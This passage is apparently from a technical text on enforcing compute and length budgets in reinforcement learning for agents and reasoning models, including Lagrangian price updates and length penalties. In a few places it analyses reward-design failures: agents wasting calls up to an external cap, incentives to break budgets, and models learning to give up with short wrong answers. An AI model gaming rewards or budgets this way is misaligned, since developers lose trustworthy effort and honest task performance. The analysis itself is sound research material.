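A fixed price suits a resource that the developer can buy at a steady rate, when the value of a success is known in the same units. The agent then takes any action worth its cost, and the total cost varies with the work. If the share of hard tasks rose from 50% to 80%, the agent charged 0.05 per call would increase its calls per task from 10 to 13.6, and the extra calls would be worth making at that price. Despite their criticism, Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences like this.

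An average limit suits a shared bill, because overruns and savings largely cancel out over many episodes. Under the average limit of 7 calls, one episode's use has a standard deviation of about 6.2 calls. Ten episodes use 70 calls in total, give or take 20, but ten thousand use 70,000, give or take about 620, or less than 1%.

For agents that work continuously, without separate episodes, Yu, Bae and Lee (*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, 2026) include the overspend so far in the agent's state. The penalty for further overspending grows with it, up to a ceiling. They prove that the total overspend over T steps grows at most roughly with the square root of T, so the average overspend per step shrinks towards zero. The proof covers only problems where the number of states is finite and the costs are known.

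Irreversible spending needs a hard cap. If an agent spends $5,000 of one customer's money on the wrong goods, spending less of other customers' money doesn't make up for that customer's loss. A probability limit is a compromise for cases where an occasional overrun is tolerable, and it is best combined with a cap on the size of any overrun.

A tight hard cap works less well when the agent can't judge difficulty in advance. Suppose the agent in the example can't tell a hard task from an easy one until it has made four calls without solving it. Finishing a hard task then takes 12 more calls. At a price of 0.07 per call these cost 0.84, less than the success is worth, so the agent carries on and solves everything. The same price made it skip every hard task when it could recognise them in advance. Under an average limit of 7, it starts every task, finishes half of the hard ones and solves 75%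 overall. Under a hard cap of 7, it still solves only half of all tasks and also wastes four calls on each hard one.

### Enforcing a cap from outside

Software around the agent can enforce a hard cap by refusing any call that would exceed it, or training can teach the agent not to make such calls. Only the software guarantees compliance, and it does so however badly the agent was trained. Kushwaha and colleagues note that developers often enforce hard limits with outside mechanisms like this.

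The guarantee depends on how accurately the software can predict what an action will use. Calls are easy to count, but a document's length is often unknown until it is fetched. To enforce a cap on tokens read, the software has to either refuse any fetch that might exceed the remaining budget or cut the result short.

An agent trained under an external cap may not learn to economise. Suppose training rewards only success and the software stops every episode at seven calls. On a hard task, the agent can make seven useless calls without losing any reward. It then averages 5.5 calls per task instead of the 2 it needs, though every episode complies with the cap. McMahan and Zhu make a related criticism of training methods that end an episode when the budget runs out but let the agent keep the reward it has collected. Such an agent has an incentive to take actions that break the budget, and its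 final policy is not guaranteed to respect any limit without the software.

An agent that has learned the cap can plan around it, for instance by saving its last call to submit a partial answer, but it may still overspend. Sootla and colleagues trained controllers with the remaining budget in their state, and in a harder set of simulated robot tasks these controllers still overspent in a few episodes. Where overspending would do real harm, it makes sense to train the agent with the cap and also keep the software in place.

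Every agent stays within budget while the software enforces it, so the developer should measure natural compliance, the share of episodes that end within budget when nothing outside the agent stops it. For the agent that wasted seven calls on every hard task, natural compliance could be as low as 50%.

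## Letting training set the price: Lagrangian methods

In the example of easy and hard tasks, no fixed price reliably made the agent average 7 calls per task. With a Lagrangian method, the developer states the limit and the training software searches for the price.

### From a limit to a price

The constrained problem is to maximise expected reward J(π) while keeping expected cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost into one quantity:

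L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. The limit is built into L through the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0 for a given policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so there is no minimum. If the policy keeps to the limit, the minimum is J(π), reached at λ = 0. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum therefore gives the best policy that keeps to the limit.

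Lagrangian methods reverse the order by setting the price first and letting the agent respond. At a fixed price, λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy can reach at price λ. D(λ) is never lower than the best reward possible within the limit, because a policy within the limit has an L at least as high as its reward. The software therefore looks for the price that minimises D(λ). D is convex, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. The slope of D is d minus the agent's expected use, so moving downhill means raising the price whenever use is above the limit.

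This gives two alternating updates:

1. Improve the policy at the current price, by maximising J(π) − λₖJ_c(π).
2. Move the price: λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(J_c(πₖ) − d)).

The step size η sets how fast the price moves. Without the floor at zero, the price could become negative when an agent stayed under the limit, which would reward it for using more. In practice, the software estimates J_c from a batch of rollouts and usually takes one or a few training steps in update 1 instead of finding the best policy. If there are several limits, each has its own price.

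### The updates on easy and hard tasks

In the example, the agent attempts hard tasks, which take 16 calls each, only when the price is below 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose the limit is an average of 7 calls, the price starts at 0, the step size is 0.005, and the agent finds the best policy in every round.

At first the agent attempts everything and averages 10 calls, so the price rises by 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 a round. After five rounds it reaches 0.075 and the agent drops the hard tasks. Average use falls to 2, and the price falls by 0.005 × 5 = 0.025. From here the prices repeat every eight rounds:

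| Round | Price | Hard tasks | Average calls | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.075 | skips | 2 | −0.025 |
| 7 | 0.050 | attempts | 10 | +0.015 |
| 8 | 0.065 | skips | 2 | −0.025 |
| 9 | 0.040 | attempts | 10 | +0.015 |
| 10 | 0.055 | attempts | 10 | +0.015 |
| 11 | 0.070 | skips | 2 | −0.025 |
| 12 | 0.045 | attempts | 10 | +0.015 |
| 13 | 0.060 | attempts | 10 | +0.015 |

Over the cycle, the agent attempts hard tasks in five rounds of eight. It averages (5 × 10 + 3 × 2)/8 = 7 calls and solves 81.25% of tasks, which is the best possible result under the limit. No single round's policy achieves this, because five of the policies exceed the limit and the other three solve only half the tasks.

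A developer who keeps only the final policy gets one of the two policies, depending on when training stops. A smaller step size doesn't change this. At 0.0005, the price ends up moving between about 0.060 and 0.064, but the agent still switches between the same two policies. The initial climb also takes 42 rounds instead of 5, and the agent exceeds the limit in every one.

The average of the policies solves the problem. For each new task, the developer could pick one of the eight rounds at random and use its policy, which amounts to attempting 62.5% of hard tasks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, so the developer would have to store every version. In this example, two saved versions would be enough, one that attempts hard tasks and one that skips them.

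### What a zero duality gap promises

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and the best reward possible within the limit. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit.

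In the example, for λ up to 1/4, D(λ) is the larger of 1 − 3λ, for attempting everything, and 0.5 + 5λ, for attempting only easy tasks. The two lines cross at λ = 1/16, where both equal 0.8125, the share of tasks that the best policy solves under a limit of 7.

The proof works because policies can be mixed. For any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose expected reward and costs are the weighted averages of theirs. Extra budget therefore never has increasing returns, which is enough to close the gap. If the agent in the example could not randomise, it would solve only 50% of tasks under the limit, while the lowest value of D would still be 0.8125. The theorem also doesn't cover hard caps, because it concerns expected cost.

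The theorem also concerns the value of the best policy, not how to find it. Knowing that the right price is 1/16 does not determine what share of hard tasks to attempt, since every share gives the same L at that price.

A real agent also can't represent every possible policy. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use aren't this flexible, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. This limitation matters less for a language model, which gives each possible token its own probability.

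Their convergence result also assumes that update 1 comes close to the best policy at each price, which means nearly solving a reinforcement-learning problem every time. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved update 1 exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With a single training step per price update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

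The result can also fail when the limit must hold in the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is above zero but disappears when there is no uncertainty about the environment.

### Why some limits defeat every fixed weighting

In the monitoring problem from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much as it can in a third place. Suppose it earns 1 for each step in the third place and λ₁ and λ₂ for each step in the other two. If both weights are below 1, the agent goes to the third place as often as its moves allow, which is half the time, leaving too little time for the other two. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever in the place with the larger one.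 The right weights are both exactly 1, but then every policy earns the same, so maximising reward doesn't distinguish the right policy from the wrong ones.

Such ties are probably common. At any fixed price, some policy that never randomises is among the best, but constrained problems often require randomising. When they do, the right price must make the randomised policy tie with others, so the reward alone can't distinguish it from them.

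The alternating updates avoid this problem by continuing to change the price. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if the updates continue indefinitely and the agent finds a best policy at each price, its behaviour meets every limit in the long run with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee applies to the whole run, so a developer can't stop the updates and expect the last policy to meet the limits.

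### Making the price part of the state

Their remedy is to train a single policy that takes the price as an input. During training, the software samples many prices and trains the policy to act well at each. After deployment, the policy stays fixed while the software measures actual use and keeps applying update 2. In the easy-and-hard example, the policy would attempt hard tasks whenever the price was below 1/16, and the changing price would produce the five rounds in eight.

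The price records past overspending. Unless the floor at zero has stopped it from falling, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the total overspend. In the example, a price of 0.075 means that the agent has gone over budget by 15 calls per task, summed over rounds. The floor limits how much credit the agent can build up by underspending.

A policy that takes the price as an input can also switch immediately when the price changes, without relearning. The researchers trained an agent on the monitoring problem in the ordinary way, and after about 382,000 rollouts one of the prices passed the point where the agent should have switched places. The policy didn't switch until about 390,000 rollouts, and the price kept rising in between.

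In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. A language-model agent could receive the price in its prompt, but this would work only if the agent had learned to respond to stated prices and the developer kept metering its use after deployment.

### Damping the oscillation

Delay also causes oscillation. The ordinary update adds up past overspending, so the price keeps rising until use falls to the limit. The price is then at its highest, and use keeps falling. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. When they trained simulated robots, they saw the typical symptom of the price lagging a quarter of a cycle behind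 the cost.

The easy-and-hard example shows the mechanism if the policy changes gradually. Let p be the share of hard tasks the agent attempts. The overspend is then 8p − 5, and L rises with p at a rate of 0.5 − 8λ. If training moves p at *a* times that rate and moves the price at η times the overspend, then

p″ = −64aη(p − 5/8),

where p″ is the acceleration of p. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so p swings around 5/8 forever.

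Stooke and colleagues replace the price update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, a standard tool of control engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current overspend, and I is its running total, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in use since the previous round, or zero if use fell. The developer chooses the three K values. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the ordinary method.

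The proportional term K_P adds friction to the spring equation, so the swings die away and p settles at 5/8 with the price at 1/16. The final policy is therefore the right one. This calculation assumes small steps and exact measurements, which real training doesn't have.

In the robot experiments, the proportional term damped the oscillations for a four-legged robot at four cost limits. Raising K_I alone also removed them, but the robot then received less reward, apparently because the Lagrange multiplier swung between extremes. The derivative term kept the cost from overshooting the limit at the start.

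If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right price also rises tenfold, and every setting in the update has to change with it. Stooke and colleagues also addressed this problem, by rescaling the cost's influence on each training step to match the reward's. Learning then looked nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

### How much the price matters in practice

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed prices with learned ones on four simulated navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and ten training runs per setting. They first trained agents at a wide range of fixed prices. The best price differed between tasks, and only prices close to it gave a high reward within the limit.

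The ordinary price update matched the best fixed price on two tasks and beat it on the other two. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning proceeding very differently when the price changes during training. One possible reason is that an agent facing a low price early on can learn the task before it has to economise.

PID control could reduce the oscillations, but it needed careful tuning and was not consistently better than the ordinary update. Spoor and colleagues compared the two partly by the best performance reached at any point in training. This measure suits a developer who can test saved versions and choose among them, but it reveals little about how often the agent exceeded the limit during training.

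Even with a learned price, developers must still choose settings such as the starting price and the step size. Setting either too high can lead to low reward, and setting it too low can lead to broken limits, according to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for such training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that PID control also oscillates. Their alternative, which borrows another technique from control engineering, reduced violations by up to 74%. Developers have nonetheless begun to use PID control with language models, as in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, which trains customer-service agents to weigh users' satisfaction against the company's costs.

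### Learned prices for shorter reasoning

Two methods use a learned price to shorten the reasoning that language models write before answering. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a limit B on the average number of tokens in a response. With L now standing for the length of a response, the reward is

r − λ × max(0, (L − B)/B),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, the software adds η × (average length/B − 1) to λ and keeps the result between zero and a ceiling. In these units, a λ of 0.3 takes 0.3 off the reward of a response twice as long as the budget.

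Unlike the Lagrangian, the reward gives no bonus to responses shorter than B. Liu and colleagues tried including that bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model. During training, accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and the average response shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, although the model later recovered. GRPO makes this kind of collapse more likely because, when every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only in the length bonus, and rescaling then strongly favours the shortest response.

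The ceiling on λ is B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed in training. It ensures that a correct answer never scores below a wrong one that fits the budget, but it also means the method can't always enforce its limit. In the easy-and-hard example, if the software stops episodes at 20 calls, the ceiling is 7/13, or about 0.54, and a solved hard task still scores 1 − 0.54 × 9/7 = 0.31. The agent would keep attempting every hard task and averaging 10 calls, with λ stuck at its ceiling.

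The theory behind LACONIC has similar gaps. Its convergence proof assumes that average length changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier, but use in the example jumps from 10 to 2. A second result shows that removing the bonus lowers accuracy by at most B/L_max, which is 50 percentage points for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000.

In experiments, the method worked much better than that bound suggests. On four maths tests, LACONIC with a budget of 2,000 tokens cut the average response of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 9,940 tokens to 2,914, and accuracy from 46.7% to 44.6%.

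Plain GRPO achieved much of this saving with no charge for length, using the same 4,000-token maximum in training. It cut the two models' responses to 3,484 and 4,892 tokens, achieving 62% and 72% of LACONIC's reductions. The learned price accounts for the rest. LACONIC was also slightly more accurate than plain GRPO on both models. On the larger Qwen3-8B, it used 46% fewer tokens than plain GRPO but was 2.8 percentage points less accurate.

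The limit applies to average use across the training problems, so use on other problems can differ. The version of DeepScaleR with a budget of 2,000 tokens used 1,556 on a standard set of school competition problems and 3,976 on the harder AIME problems. During training, average length stayed near the budget for all four budgets tested, from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, with no other setting changed. A tenfold change in step size also made little difference to the final results, which is more reassuring than OmniSafe's warning.

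The other method, *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), updates the penalty weight in nearly the same way and also penalises only responses over the target length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and *LEASH* clips the final reward to that range. Because a wrong answer already scores the minimum, only correct answers lose reward for being long.

With a target of 4k tokens, LEASH cut the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four sets of competition problems from 15,727 tokens to 5,873, and accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9%. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a stronger model, a 12k target cut the average response from 19,553 tokens to 14,428, and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.6%. An 8k target cut the average further, to 12,042 tokens, with accuracy at 70.1%.

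### Learned against fixed prices

Both groups also trained models at a fixed price, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives averages over each group's maths tests.

| Method, model and target | Price | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | learned | 1,643 | 47.1% |
| | fixed at 0.001 | 3,396 | 46.8% |
| | fixed at 0.01 | 2,897 | 45.6% |
| | fixed at 0.05 | 1,528 | 41.5% |
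| LEASH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4k | learned | 5,873 | 33.9% |
| | fixed at 0.1 | 6,635 | 31.5% |
| LEASH, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12k | learned | 14,428 | 74.6% |
| | fixed at 0.2 | 15,953 | 73.5% |
| LEASH, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8k | learned | 12,042 | 70.1% |
| | fixed at 0.2 | 12,072 | 69.9% |

The largest difference is in the LACONIC experiment, where the learned price gave 5.5 points more accuracy than the fixed price of 0.05 at a similar length. The advantage in LEASH is smaller and almost disappears at the 8k target. In LEASH's tests on general science and knowledge questions, the fixed price was slightly more accurate than the learned one at the 12k target (71.2% against 70.4%) but less accurate at 8k.

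These comparisons favour the learned price, but the fixed prices were barely tuned. LEASH tried one fixed price per target, which was the learned price's starting value. LACONIC tried three, with none between 0.01 and 0.05. Spoor and colleagues searched a much wider range, and their best fixed price equalled the learned one on half the tasks. The more dependable benefit of learning the price is that the developer doesn't have to search for it.

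In the LEASH run with the 4k target, the weight on the length penalty peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. The average training response had fallen from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target, and it stayed there with almost no penalty. Longer responses may simply have earned no more reward. But if the penalty alone had kept responses short, they should have grown again as its weight fell, so training had probably left the model with a habit of brevity.

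## Length penalties in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. An ordinary language model can solve 8x + 9 = 23 in about 50 tokens, while a reasoning model may write more than 1,000. A length penalty lowers the reward for long responses. LACONIC and LEASH adjust the penalty's weight during training, but many methods fix it in advance. They differ mainly in what they compare a response's length with, and in whether they also penalise wrong answers for length.

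### Why rewarding only the answer tends to lengthen reasoning

A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise reasoning tokens or tool calls, so even a check that only occasionally catches a mistake is worth writing. Checking and starting again often help on hard problems, so training reinforces them, and the model can carry the habit over to problems that don't need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that models wrote more and more unnecessary reasoning on trivial inputs as training went on. GRPO's averaging over the tokens in each attempt may add to the effect.

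Reasoning doesn't always get longer, however. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems for accuracy alone. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its average response fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, while accuracy stayed at 88.8%. Training limited reasoning to 8,192 tokens. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, so the limit probably discouraged long responses.

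### Comparing correct answers with each other

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge each correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same question:

reward = 1{correct} × (1 − α σ((ℓ − m)/s)).

Here 1{correct} is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the response's length, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength α is at least 0 and less than 1.

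Suppose four attempts at a question are correct and have 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. Their mean is 700 and their standard deviation about 224. With α at 0.4, they earn:

| Length | Standard deviations from the mean | σ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.34 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 600 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 800 | +0.45 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | +1.34 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Answers of 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens would earn the same four rewards. An extra 200 tokens on the first question would therefore reduce the reward as much as an extra 2,000 on the second, and a problem that needs long reasoning isn't at a disadvantage.

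The drawback is that the pressure to shorten answers never stops, because some correct answers will always be longer than average. If a question has just two correct answers and they differ by only two tokens, each is still one standard deviation from the mean, so the shorter one earns 0.89 and the longer one 0.71.

Arora and Zanette compute each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its own. They don't divide by the spread as GRPO does, so a smaller α does reduce the pressure to be short. Length matters most on questions the model already answers reliably. In the example, where all four answers are correct, the advantages are about +0.16, +0.06, −0.06 and −0.16, so training makes the two longer answers less likely. If a fifth attempt is wrong and earns 0, the correct answers get +0.35, +0.25, +0.15 and +0.05, and the wrong one gets −0.80.

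After only 100 steps of training with a length penalty, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from early 2025, used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K's school-level word problems, with similar accuracy. On MATH's competition problems it used 30% fewer tokens and lost about 1% in accuracy. On the harder 2024 AIME problems it used 16% fewer and became slightly more accurate. The savings were largest on the easiest problems, where the original model presumably wasted the most tokens. This pattern is still informative, although the model is long out of date.

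*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes two later methods, ALP and DRPO, that change how the length penalty applies to different answers. ALP penalises length more on questions the model usually solves and less on questions it usually fails. DRPO weights correct answers only against each other, so the training signal for a correct answer stays positive however long it is. Under DRPO, training would reinforce the 800-token and 1,000-token answers in the example more weakly, but it wouldn't discourage them.

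### Why a short wrong answer must earn nothing

In Arora and Zanette's formula, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Suppose instead that every response received the reward for brevity, right or wrong:

reward = 1{correct} + 0.4 × (1 − σ).

With the same mean and spread, a model that solves a problem one time in five by writing 1,000 tokens earns an average reward of 0.28 (0.2 for correctness plus 0.08 for brevity). A wrong guess of 50 tokens earns 0.38, so the model does better by giving up at once. The same is true of any problem it has less than about a 30% chance of solving with 1,000 tokens.

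Penalising every response, with a reward of 1{correct} − 0.4σ, doesn't help because it only lowers all the rewards by 0.4. Under the original formula, the long attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.14 and the guess gets nothing, so the model should keep trying.

A penalty can also be based on the use of particular words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training reduced the reward for a correct answer according to how many words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" it contained. The developers wanted to stop the model from thinking aloud in its answers. Near the end of training, the average maths response had 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters differed less, at 0.21 compared with 0.75, so the responses were also shorter with the penalty. These counts can't show whether the model stopped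 checking its work or only stopped saying that it was checking.

### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added an instruction to think for *n* tokens to every question, drew *n* at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a model called L1-Exact with

reward = 1{correct} − α|n − ℓ|, where α = 0.0003.

Each 1,000 tokens above or below the target length lowers the score by 0.3. A model that needs only 500 tokens but is told to use 3,000 therefore loses 0.75 if it stops at 500, so it learns to fill its allowance rather than to be frugal. A correct answer that misses the target by 3,500 tokens scores −0.05, slightly less than the 0 given to a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

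A second model, L1-Max, treats *n* as an upper limit:

reward = 1{correct} × clip(α(n − ℓ) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and shorter ones earn more. If α is again 0.0003, finishing 1,000 tokens early earns 0.8, and a correct answer about 1,670 tokens over the limit earns nothing. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length. Aggarwal and Welleck made the edge gradual so that a correct answer slightly over the limit would still beat a wrong one.

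L1 was trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B on maths problems only, for 700 steps with the first reward and then 120 with the second. On maths tests, its average response length came within about 3% of the target. Long and short responses can cancel out in this average, so it shows compliance with something like an average limit, not a hard cap.

L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same base model trained with a 4,000-token maximum and no stated targets. L1-Max matched that model, sometimes with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. When held to short responses averaging 720 tokens, L1-Max scored 46.2% across four maths tests, while an ordinary model of similar size scored 41.0% with 752 tokens. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 also scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing. Budget forcing, which needs no training, cuts the model off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait"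 to make it continue, and it often interrupts reasoning halfway through. These scores are now out of date, but newer models should also do better when they plan for a limit than when they are cut off by one.

Aggarwal and Welleck also tested L1 on subjects outside its length training, using graduate-level science questions (GPQA), law-school admission questions (LSAT) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU). On GPQA and LSAT, accuracy rose with the stated budget much as it had in maths. On MMLU the relationship was weaker, probably because recalling a fact takes little reasoning. The average length error grew to between 20% and 40%.

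The larger errors came mainly at high budgets on tasks such as MMLU, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. If the model fell short of its target on these tasks, it missed the requested length but wasted no tokens. The test shows that L1 follows a stated length budget on unfamiliar subjects, at least loosely. It is weaker evidence of whether the model can determine how much reasoning a question needs without being given a budget.

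### Ramps and cut-offs near a maximum length

A developer who mainly wants to stop very long responses can leave ordinary ones alone. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, does this with what *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes as a hard cut-off and an earlier threshold, beyond which the penalty gradually increases. With a maximum length L and a ramp w tokens wide, the amount added to the reward is

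- 0 if ℓ ≤ L − w
- (L − w − ℓ)/w if L − w < ℓ ≤ L
- −1 if ℓ > L.

If the maximum is 16,000 tokens and the penalty ramps up over the last 4,000, a response of 12,000 tokens loses nothing and one of 14,000 loses 0.5. Without the ramp, a sound solution cut off just before its answer gets the same score as nonsense, and no smaller penalty discourages the model from getting close to the limit. The method does little to shorten typical responses because it doesn't penalise tokens below the ramp.

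An even simpler method is plain truncation, which stops the response at L tokens and gives a reward of 1 if a correct answer has appeared by then and 0 otherwise. This can reduce accuracy. A training recipe called DLER is meant to recover the lost accuracy by fixing the rest of the training instead of designing a better penalty.

A tight length limit makes many attempts fail, so groups of attempts give a noisy training signal or none at all. DLER divides rewards by their spread across a whole batch of questions, which is steadier than the spread within one small group. It skips questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It also allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, which keeps the model trying different approaches.

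These repairs don't fully make up for unsuitable training data. A model originally trained on high-quality private data can lose accuracy when others train it further on a small public dataset, and length penalties make the loss worse. DLER merges selected parameter changes from this further training back into the original model, which recovered all the lost accuracy while still cutting output tokens by 47%.

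### How training collapses

Length penalties sometimes work well for several hundred steps and then ruin the model. Lee and colleagues compared 11 rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, with identical training and 16 attempts per question. In one set of runs, a correct answer earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a second length term with weight β applied to wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the model started at 88.8% and 5,553 tokens.

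| Weight β on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

At step 400, the second and third runs look like the best of the five because they have halved their token use and lost only one percentage point of accuracy. By step 800, they have lost more than 20 percentage points.

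Lee and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's normalisation, which cancels out the size of the length penalty when the attempts' rewards differ only because of length. If every attempt at a question is wrong, a penalty weight of 0.01 therefore pushes the model towards short wrong answers as hard as a weight of 0.10 does. As the attempts become more similar in length, the normalisation turns ever smaller differences into an equally strong training signal.

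In a group of 16, no normalised advantage can exceed about 3.9, so describing the advantage as growing without bound when lengths converge overstates the problem. The damage more likely builds up over many groups in which every answer is wrong, each of which encourages the model to give up sooner.

The runs in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Their printed formula subtracts β(1 − ℓ/L) from the reward for a wrong answer, which penalises short wrong answers more than long ones and should, if anything, lengthen them. Either the formula contains a mistake or something else caused those collapses. One of the two runs that applied no length term to wrong answers also collapsed.

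Better evidence comes from a reward that penalises every response for length, 1{correct} − 0.3ℓ/L. Training with it ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. Across all the methods, Lee and colleagues counted collapses in eight of the eight cases where a continuous length term applied to wrong answers, and in one of the six other cases. Methods that use a simple threshold were stable even when they penalised wrong answers, probably because two wrong answers on the same side of the threshold receive the same reward, which leaves normalisation no difference to magnify. This favours plain truncation. DAPO's ramp does give wrong answers of different lengths different rewards, but only in the last stretch before the maximum length.

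Correct answers can cause a similar collapse when every attempt in a group succeeds, because length is again the only difference between their rewards. This may be what happened in the second run. Lee and colleagues' method, the adaptive correct-only efficiency reward (ACOER), is designed to prevent both kinds of collapse. It applies no length term to wrong answers and gives correct ones a reward of 1 plus a bonus for being short relative to a budget, normally 85% of the recent average length of correct answers. The budget falls with that average, so the bonus doesn't grow just because all responses have become shorter.

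ACOER also adjusts the weight of the bonus. The weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at each adjustment while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points over the last 100 steps. This resembles the learned penalty weights in Lagrangian methods, except that ACOER reacts to lost accuracy instead of excess use. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction. The method has several settings of its own, and the evidence for it comes from one small model.

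One warning sign is length that keeps falling quickly while accuracy holds, as in the second and third runs at step 400. Another is right and wrong answers shrinking to a similar length, as they did in the collapsed models. Relying on a single test can also hide the damage. The first run in the table counted as stable, with 84.4% on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on the harder problems of OlympiadBench and from 30% to 10% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

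### Hard problems and larger budgets

Even a penalty that doesn't cause a collapse can remove reasoning needed to solve hard problems. MATH-500 has five difficulty levels. With ACOER, Qwen3-1.7B used 79% fewer tokens on the easiest level and lost no accuracy. On the hardest level it used 53% fewer, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The overall score fell by only 0.4 percentage points because small gains at the middle levels offset most of this loss. On the three harder test sets, though, ACOER matched or exceeded the original model's accuracy, so the evidence of harm is mixed.

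A model trained at one tight token limit can keep its reasoning short even when it is given a larger budget, and then fail on problems that longer reasoning would have solved. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a remedy that alternates between two phases of training. In the first, a token budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the second, there is no budget, and the model can use the full length that training allows.

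If a problem has a budget of 2,000 tokens and the model also knows a more reliable solution that takes 5,000, training phases that enforce the budget would discourage the longer solution. Phases without a limit reward it in full, so it should remain available. L1 gives similar protection by training with random length targets, which include both 100-token and 4,000-token instructions. In either case, the model's performance at a large budget is worth testing, because a developer who tests only at the training limit won't notice if the model has lost its longer solutions.

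### Effort levels in current models

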